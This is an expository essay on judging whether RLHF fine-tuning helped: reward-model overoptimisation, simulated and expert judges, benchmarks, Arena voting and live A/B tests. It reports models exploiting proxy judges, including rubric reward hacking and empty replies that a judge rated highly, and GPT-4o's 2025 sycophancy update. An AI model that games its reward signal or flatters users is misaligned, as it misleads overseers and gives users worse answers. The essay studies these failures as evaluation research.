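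This large reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked both the proxy score, which came from that small model, and the gold score, which came from the large one.

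They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

The gold score followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score was

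best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the largest gain is 1.25, reached by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16, although the proxy score is higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

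Larger reward models and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising drift from the starting model, a standard safeguard in RLHF, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

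Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score never goes down. A fall means that the reward model's errors change as the answers change. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data that the reward model learned from, so it gives higher scores to longer answers without limit. Training then pushes the language model past the length at which more text helps.

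### How the curves have held up

The reinforcement learning formula also predicts how much a team gains by stopping to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model. If it covers the distance d in k rounds of length d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

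Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true preference and a 410-million-parameter language model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though most variants improved little after the third and all still showed some after the fourth. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds helped a great deal. Restarting each round from the original model was safe, but runs that continued from an overoptimised model often failed to recover.

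Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple rule for how the number of labels affects the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a training method can't expect to do better than pick the best of those. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly with the number of draws, which gives the limit

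gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A team with few labels gains nothing by letting K grow far beyond log(pM) and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true preference and using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √log M, a team that goes from 600 comparisons to 360,000 gets only 1.4 times the gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The experiments only reweighted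 or selected answers from a fixed model, and the paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work.

The fall in gold score can be avoided. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test in which an ordinary reinforcement learning method overoptimized, while the paper's own method raised both the gold and proxy scores throughout the run. Many developers now use a model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and this kind of reward can be overoptimized too. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A team that kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy score would have missed the one with the highest gold score.

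### Simulated annotators

The large reward model in the 2022 experiment always gave the same verdict on the same pair. People don't always do so, and Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that this inconsistency changes a simulation's results. They built 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. They used the same annotators in evaluations, without the reversals.

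They then compared the simulation with real crowdworkers. Starting from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, they trained models on simulated labels and had the simulated annotators judge them. They did the same with crowdworkers' labels and crowdworkers as judges. In both cases, they ranked systems by their win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Across eleven systems, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Some of these systems were existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the judges differed between the rankings. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

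The sizes of the improvements carried over less well than their order. The table gives the change in win rate from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −0.1 | −6.4 |

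Each change has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so chance could explain some of the differences. Still, a team that had run only the simulation would have expected a five-point gain from fine-tuning on best-of-n answers and would probably have got less.

The simulation's results also depended on its noise. Dubois and colleagues replaced the simulation's 13 annotators with GPT-4 and a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its verdicts varied much less, scoring 0.10 on a measure of variability where human annotators scored 0.35 and the noisy simulation 0.43. With GPT-4's labels, overoptimisation disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred reinforcement learning. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors for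 training to exploit. A judge can therefore match people well on single pairs and still rank training methods incorrectly.

The noisy simulation was useful for choosing a method, but training on its labels did not improve the model. When people judged the models, the one trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the starting model. The one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. A team that used the noisy simulation to choose a method would have had to train again on human labels to get that improvement.

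### A strong model in the expert's place

The crowdworkers' instructions were short and simple. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied a case closer to the one in which comparisons take an hour. Experts in this case can judge the work well but only have time to judge a small part of it. Ye and Benton asked how few expert judgments a training method needs.

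A strong model stood in for the expert. It wrote a critique of each output and scored the output from 0 to 100, and this score counted as the true preference. The model being trained, called the policy, was much weaker. The proxy that scored outputs during training was based on the same weak model.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. This setting used 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. In the other setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The roughly 360 proposals came from earlier participants in two research training programmes. The experts were not perfectly consistent. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

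Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered:

(score reached − starting score) / (highest score from training directly on the expert − starting score).

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, and used on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. In the weak-judge baseline, the proxy got the same grading instructions as the expert, and training used only the proxy's scores. This achieved 8% of the gain from training on the expert's scores for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Even these results relied partly on the expert, because Ye and Benton used its scores to find the checkpoint just before they began to fall.

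They tried to improve the proxy in two ways. The first was to change its prompt. The expert model graded some of the policy's latest answers, and a strong model turned 10 of these gradings into a rubric. They generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way, kept the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's, and trained until the expert's score on a sample of 100 answers fell. Then they wrote new rubrics and continued training.

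The other way was to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's full written gradings, adding gradings of the policy's new answers every few hundred steps.

| | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| New prompts for the proxy | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
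| Fine-tuned proxy, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For stories, the smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 per round, and the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round. New prompts quickly stopped helping. The expert's score hardly rose after the first round of rubrics, and on research plans the rubrics did no better than the weak judge alone. Showing the proxy a few graded examples worked only in the set-up where each story prompt had its own examples. Picking answers that were hard for the proxy to grade was no better than picking at random.

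The expert's written critiques mattered more than its scores. A proxy that learned only the scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest run. A proxy that learned only from the critiques closed about 80% of the gap, as much as one that learned from both. A team that pays experts to judge outputs should therefore ask for their reasons too.

Even with these savings, a team would need a lot of expert time if the experts were people. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgments for stories, mostly to detect overoptimisation and choose between proxies. At an hour each, those judgments would take the ten experts in the earlier examples 15 weeks. A twentyfold saving on stories still leaves roughly 7,500 judgments, which would take the same experts more than 37 weeks.

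A recovery of 100% means that the policy scored as well with Opus as it would have after training directly on Opus's scores. This ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, because Ye and Benton stopped the direct training by hand when the outputs became too repetitive. Full recovery also doesn't show that people would prefer the stories. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The two settings differ in the task, the strength of the policy and whether the proxy and expert come from the same developer, so it is hard to tell why the weak judge did so much better on research plans.

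### How well correlation predicted success

It would save a lot of training if a team could tell beforehand whether a proxy was good enough. Ye and Benton looked at how closely the proxy's scores followed the expert's among different answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. There is a simple argument for this measure. A small step of training makes an answer more likely in proportion to A, the amount by which its proxy score exceeds the average for that prompt. The expert's average score should then change by about

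η × (mean of A × the expert's score),

where η is the size of the step. If the proxy and the expert tend to favor the same answers, this is positive and training should help.

Among proxies made in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually led to better results. But in later rounds of the rubric method, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. A more detailed version of the calculation, which used the actual training updates, overwhelmingly predicted gains even when the score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because losses can be much more sudden than gains, for instance when the policy starts to write answers that are incoherent or far too long.

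The correlation also fell during training, and its initial value did not predict how fast it would fall. Ye and Benton retrained the story model from the beginning with each round's fine-tuned proxy. All the proxies correlated about equally well with the expert on the untrained model's answers, but after several hundred steps, those from later rounds correlated better. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap, while the first-round proxy did not. Measuring the correlation takes about 1,000 expert judgments, so repeating it at every checkpoint would be expensive.

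### Experts and non-experts

Ye and Benton's design is a version of sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The original form uses real people, and the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. For example, it might answer medical questions better than a layperson but worse than a specialist. The non-experts try to train or evaluate the model with whatever help the method gives them, and the experts take no part until they judge the result. If the method has worked, the non-experts end up with roughly the model, or the verdict, that the experts would have produced.

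An evaluator can use this to test an inexpensive procedure directly. Suppose generalists with a model assistant compare two medical models and prefer the new one 58% of the time, while specialists judging the same pairs prefer it 49% of the time. The assistant has not made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. The team learns this from one specialist study and can improve the procedure before using it elsewhere.

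In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, objects that sandwiching won't scale because eventually there will be nobody left to pay for better labels. The method can only be tested on tasks where there are experts to trust, and the most worrying tasks have none. The results can still be useful for today's tasks, but nobody can check whether the method succeeds on the tasks where people will most want to rely on it.

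The difficulty remains when models replace people. Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI had small models label data for larger ones. The larger model often did clearly better than its supervisor on ordinary language tasks, but it gained very little on reward modelling, where the task is to predict which answer people prefer. Leike calls this reasoning by analogy, because people are different from small models. Still, the result suggests caution about applying findings from a setting where the expert is stronger, like Ye and Benton's, to one where the expert is weaker.

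Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* proposes an alternative that doesn't require a better expert. Someone inserts a flaw into a real answer, so the original is known to be the better of the two even if nobody can say how good it was. In a randomised trial, each evaluator sees only the original or only the flawed version and has to look for the flaw. A team could insert similar flaws into the answers of a fine-tuned model and its predecessor. If judges find 60% of the inserted flaws in the old model's answers and 40% in the new one's, errors are harder to see in the new model's answers, and its win rate is probably too high.

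The flaws have to resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. This is hard because people tend to insert obvious flaws, and a judge may notice the edit without understanding what is wrong.

### What has to carry over

A result from a simulated preference applies to a real one only if the differences between the two preferences don't affect the result. A team can't check this directly, but it can change the simulation in the ways that matter most and see whether the result still holds.

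Label noise is the easiest part of the simulation to change. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of pairs. If each departs from a shared view independently and equally often, each does so about 18% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. The team can run the simulation with 0%, 18% and 35% of the labels reversed. In a similar test by Aouad and colleagues, the curve kept its general shape when a third of the labels changed. Random reversals don't imitate experts' personal tastes, so the team should also divide the labelling among judges that differ in a consistent way, as Dubois and colleagues did.

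The gap in ability between the expert and the policy is harder to match. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation relies on a judge much stronger than the model in training, which a laboratory building the strongest model doesn't have. The team can keep the same expert and train policies of several sizes to see whether the benefit shrinks as the policy approaches the expert's ability. One size is not enough, because Ye and Benton found that new prompts raised recovery from 8% to 35% for Qwen3-8B but had no effect on the stronger Haiku 4.5.

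The most difficult part of these experiments is reproducing the kinds of error that occur with human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that reward models resemble one another, so a small one may make fewer damaging mistakes when predicting a large one's preferences than when predicting people's. Their labels also match the true preference exactly, so their experiment can't show what happens when labelers choose answers that only look right.

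*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models from different developers. It treats this panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. The judge and the panel use the same rubrics, so the comparison isolates errors in applying a rubric and misses errors in the rubric itself.

A team can add the missing kind of error to its simulation by giving the labelling judge less information than the judge that defines the true preference. For programming tasks, the labelling judge might only read the code, while the truth judge also sees the results of running it. This imitates the difference between a two-minute comparison and an hour-long one, and lets training exploit whatever a quick reading misses. The team should also repeat the experiment with a truth judge from another developer.

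The same runs can test the measurement the team plans to use on its real model. The team applies its usual model judge and correction to each simulated model and compares the result with the known win rate. The test should include some models that have not improved, such as later checkpoints of an overoptimized run. If the measurement shows an improvement for those, it is likely to do the same for a real model with the same fault.

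Even when all these variations give the same result, a team shouldn't copy the stopping point from the simulation. In Ye and Benton's runs, the step at which overoptimisation began could differ greatly from one run to the next. The team needs new expert judgments from the real run to find out whether the model has passed its peak.

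## Evidence from checkable tasks and from users' behaviour

Simulations test a training method. To test its actual fine-tuned model without asking experts to compare answers, a team can use checkable tasks, such as maths problems or programming exercises, where anyone with the solution or a set of tests can mark an answer right or wrong. It can also observe what people do when they use the model for their own purposes, on a public voting site or in a live product.

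### What right and wrong answers can show

Checkable tasks show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's abilities. Both models answer the same questions, and the team counts the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the old model alone gets 60 right and the new model alone gets 40. Accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 4. If both models are right about 70% of the time, using different questions for each model would make the interval twice as wide.

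The team can also use the same 100 questions to test the judge, by showing it both answers without the solution. Suppose it picks the new model's wrong answer in 18 of the 60 pairs where only the old model is right, and the old model's wrong answer in 4 of the other 40. The judge then gives the new model 54 wins out of 100, although the new model was right 40 times. The new model's mistakes are harder for this judge to spot, so the win rate it gives the new model is probably too high on other tasks of this kind. The test works equally well with human judges, and it takes no expert time because the solutions are already known.

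### When the win rate rises and ability falls

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tracked accuracy alongside the win rate assigned by a judge. They used an online form of DPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels pairs of them, and the model trains on those labels before writing new answers. They mainly wanted to know whether selecting the most informative pairs for labelling is worthwhile. Selection took about 20 times as long per cycle as drawing pairs at random, and it didn't consistently raise the win rate.

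Oh and colleagues trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow general instructions. The judges included a small and fairly weak reward model (DeBERTa), two stronger reward models (Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the trained model's win rate against its starting version. To measure general ability, they averaged accuracy over seven standard benchmarks.

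The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, with randomly drawn pairs. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training goal | Judge | Win rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 98% | −5.3 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | 61% | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 85% | +0.5 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | 89% | +0.8 |
| General instructions | DeBERTa | 74% | +0.9 |
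| General instructions | Skywork | 43% | −9.4 |

The top row is the clearest case of a misleading win rate, because the judge almost always preferred the trained model and every run lost accuracy. Some of the other averages are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points on average when trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa, but the spread between runs implies that at least one run had a win rate below one half, so the judge may have detected the damage. Skywork failed to detect a collapse when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on selected pairs for general instructions. All three runs must have won more than half of their comparisons, yet at least one lost more than 17 points of accuracy.

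Reading a handful of answers would have exposed the worst failures. Asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa replied with a claim about an election. In a run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. (An empty reply can't be harmful, which may be why the judge liked it.)

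The experiment shows that a win rate from the training judge can't rule out damage to the model. It doesn't establish that preference optimisation usually causes damage, because the models are small and average accuracy never changed by more than about 1.2 points with GPT-5 judges.

A loss of accuracy counts against the new model if people need the lost ability for prompts in the target distribution. Someone who wants a harmless companion for small talk may not care about losing five points on a science quiz, but a chemist would. Unchanged accuracy is only weak support for the new model, since a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model's answers have become tedious or evasive.

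### When nobody can mark the answers

Checkable tasks get scarcer as models improve. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how mathematics benchmarks went from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days, and how models mastered each new generation of problems faster than the last. They expect that people will eventually be unable to write hard enough questions or confirm the answers. A test that both models have mastered can still reveal a collapse in ability, but not a loss of ability on harder problems.

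The proposal relies on the fact that an error can be much easier to confirm than a whole solution. One model writes a question and another answers it. The questioner then tries to find a specific error in the answer, such as a counterexample or an algebra mistake. Other models vote on whether the alleged error is real, and if they disagree, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if no criticism of it succeeds. In a trial with eight models on mathematics, the scores correlated with conventional benchmarks.

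A team could compare its old and new models by having critics search both sets of answers for errors and asking experts to check only the errors the critics allege. If the experts confirm errors in 30% of the new model's answers and 20% of the old one's, that counts against the new model. An answer with no confirmed errors may still be wrong, and critics may find one model's writing style easier to attack. The method also needs tasks with identifiable errors, so it would be little help with short stories.

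### How much of a preference fits into criteria

Correctness is only one reason for choosing an answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a preference people can put into words. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used 317 million decisions that people had already made, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke, rather than asking for new ratings. They turned these decisions into 42 tasks of predicting which texts people had favoured.

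For most tasks they compared three kinds of predictor:

- Programs that run automatic checks on the text, such as whether a code change breaks existing tests.
- Programs plus written criteria, which a language model applies. One criterion for mathematics is whether every inference is justified.
- A language model with 8 billion parameters that learned from the texts and decisions directly, so it could also pick up qualities that nobody had written down.

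They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen favored text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is therefore

(AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5).

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 0.165/0.292, or 57%.

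Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85% or more in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and at 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The share was lower for some individual tasks than for their field as a whole, with up to 26% missing in mathematics and 28% in coding. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%.

The result for mathematics poses the biggest problem for relying on checkable tasks. On a mathematics forum, automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which answers users accepted (AUC at most 0.55), while written criteria did better (about 0.65). Users may still care about errors. A program can verify only part of an informal proof, and if most posted answers were correct, users had to choose on other grounds.

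Criteria worked best for experts' choices and worst for public votes. In academic work, they captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes and 58% of what was predictable about citations. A rubric may therefore substitute better for a panel of specialists than for the general public.

All of these percentages depend on the trained model. A better model would predict more of the preference, so the criteria's share would shrink. Part of the model's advantage may also be unrelated to quality. When Spangher and colleagues corrected the story predictor for features that affect votes for reasons other than quality, its AUC fell by about 0.05. People wrote all the texts behind these figures, so the shares may differ for comparisons of chatbot answers.

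Spangher and colleagues also had the predictors choose among machine-written texts. The text ranked highest by the trained model averaged around the 70th percentile in the ranking by criteria, but the text ranked highest by the criteria averaged only around the 60th percentile in the trained model's ranking. Nobody checked which of these texts people preferred. Still, the asymmetry suggests that choosing by written criteria loses some of the qualities the criteria leave out, and fine-tuning a model on a rubric could do the same.

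If the new model more often fails a criterion that the experts consider essential, that is evidence against it. A higher rubric score is weak evidence in its favor, particularly if a similar rubric supplied the training signal.

### What public votes measure

Voting sites capture the part of a preference that people don't put into words, because voters don't have to explain their choices. On Chatbot Arena, described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and converts the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. A 17-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

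This is a real human preference, but only that of the people who visit the site. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, warns that its voters tend to be people already interested in AI. They may also write short, simple prompts to test the models rather than to get something done.

The mix of voters can change a ranking. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Between age groups, a model's rank moved by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically tied, so some of this movement is probably noise. (All three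 researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.)

Suppose people under 55 choose the new model 58% of the time and older people choose it 46% of the time. On a site where 70% of the voters are under 55, it wins 54% of comparisons. If 70% of the customers are 55 or over, it wins just under half of comparisons among them. Petrova and colleagues could reweight their results to match the census because they knew who had voted, but a team can't do this with anonymous votes.

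### Private tests on a public site

A developer can also fit a model to the site's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose which to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models.

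Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, but a company that picks its best score benefits from this kind of error. The highest of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about two standard errors too high. If the margin of error is 21 points either way, the excess is also about 21 points, enough to make a model that is no better appear to win 53% of the time.

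The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

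New votes remove the luck but not the real differences in how much voters like each version. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates on internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, although chance may explain part of that difference. LMArena considers it good if the site helps companies find their best model. That makes sense if the site's voters are the people the company wants to please. For any other target, the score partly measures how hard the company searched for a version that these voters like. The developer and blogger Willison also objects that LMArena's reply didn't address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores.

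The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta listed on the site was also not the one the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Until the operators added the downloadable version, the score gave little information about the model people could use.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had described anonymous tests of unreleased models since 2024, although Singh and colleagues call the private testing undisclosed. After the criticism, the operators promised to state explicitly that a company may test several versions. By September 2025, LMArena was marking the score of any model it had tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in, and it had a public list of retired models. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena, as the site is now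 called, still lets a company test several unreleased versions and shares the results only with that company.

A new model that scores clearly below its predecessor in Arena votes from the same months has evidence against it, provided Arena's voters and prompts resemble the target users and their prompts. This comparison may be unavailable because Arena can retire a model once a newer one in the same series appears. A high score is weaker evidence for the new model if the team tested several versions on Arena and kept the winner, or trained on Arena data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and 500 fixed prompts, so this result isn't evidence about human votes.

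### Live tests on users

A company with enough users can run an A/B test by giving the new model to a random group of them, leaving the rest with the old one, and comparing what the two groups do. The prompts are real, and the users have a stake in the answers.

But each user sees only one model, so a live test doesn't estimate a win rate. Suppose the new model's answers are slightly better on 90% of prompts, but not enough to change whether users keep them, and on the other 10% they are so bad that users discard them. People who saw both answers would choose the new model 90% of the time, yet the share of answers that users keep would fall.

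Each kind of behaviour can also mean more than one thing.

| What users do | Why it may reflect a better answer | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an answer or suggestion | They found it good enough to use | They missed an error, or accepting took less effort than checking |
| Edit it less | It needed fewer corrections | They read it less carefully, or gave up and wrote their own |
| Come back more often | Earlier answers helped | The first answer failed, or they enjoy the flattery |
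| Rate it highly | They were satisfied at the time | Few people rate answers, and they do so before seeing the consequences |

Most of these problems arise because the company measures too soon. A user who accepts a block of code after ten seconds has made a quick judgment, much like those in the two-minute comparisons discussed earlier. The company learns more about the code's quality by checking whether it is still in the program a month later. It can also ask a sample of users, a week after they receive an answer, whether it turned out to be useful.

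Detecting small differences takes a lot of data here too. Suppose 80% of the old model's ratings are positive. Detecting a rise to 81% with the new model takes about 33,000 ratings per model at 90% power. If users rate one answer in a hundred, that means 3.3 million answers per model. Ratings from the same user tend to be similar, so the number needed is higher.

Results also depend on how a signal is defined. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site now scores models on what happens when they work as agents, including how often their commands fail. In 2026 Arena changed the calculation to count a session without failures in a model's favor, and many models moved in the ranking although the models had not changed. A team should therefore define its signals before it sees the results.

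If users of the new model undo more of its work, correct it more often or gradually stop using it, that is evidence against the claim that people prefer it. A rise in immediate approval is much weaker evidence for the claim, as OpenAI discovered in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of what followed. OpenAI used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour.

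According to the newsletter Interconnects, the update had gone through tests of ability on fixed questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a live test that tracked ratings and time spent with the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the offline tests generally looked good, especially those of behaviour, and that the small number of users in the live test seemed to like the model.

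Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its change in tone and style, but OpenAI still released the model. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but they had not told the testers to look for it, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for it.

Users soon noticed that the model praised them excessively. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It described the withdrawn update as overly flattering or agreeable, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer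 who said that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

The live test may well have accurately measured what it was designed to measure, but people can enjoy a flattering answer when they get it and still not want an assistant that flatters them every day. The test also counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped train the model, so it had the same weakness as any evaluation that reuses the training signal.

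According to Willison (2025), the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the live test overrule the testers' impressions. That is easier to say in hindsight, since testers must often find a new model odd in ways that turn out not to matter. But when experienced testers are uneasy and no existing test covers what bothers them, good results on those tests are no reason to dismiss the concern. The team can delay the release long enough to identify and measure what the testers noticed.

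Sycophancy is fairly easy to measure with a checkable task. A team can take 500 questions that both models normally answer correctly, add a confident but wrong opinion from the user, and count how often each model abandons the right answer. If the old model does so 15% of the time and the new one 30%, that counts against the new model however many thumbs-up it gets, at least for users who want correct answers.

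In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the main change to the launch process is that OpenAI now intends to test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk.

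## Combining the proxy experiments into one verdict

A team may now have a win rate from a model judge, a few hundred expert comparisons, a change in accuracy on checkable tasks, and a simulation in which its training method worked. These results may conflict, and even if they agree, they may all be wrong for the same reason. The team has to ask which explanation fits all of them. Researchers in several fields call this triangulation, after the surveying method of calculating a hard-to-measure distance from easier measurements.

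### Several methods for one question

Psychologists have long faced the same problem, since nobody can observe a person's honesty directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. They advised researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method (part of discriminant validity).

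In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test's scores for courtesy. The children probably rated their general impression of each classmate.

A model judge can fail in the same way. Suppose it scores 20 models for accuracy and clarity, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. Its accuracy scores, however, correlate at only 0.3 with marks from an answer key. A team that counts accuracy and clarity as two pieces of evidence would be counting one general impression twice. Benchmarks can also agree for a reason other than the one the team cares about. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" researchers extract statistically from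 many benchmark scores often just reflect model size.

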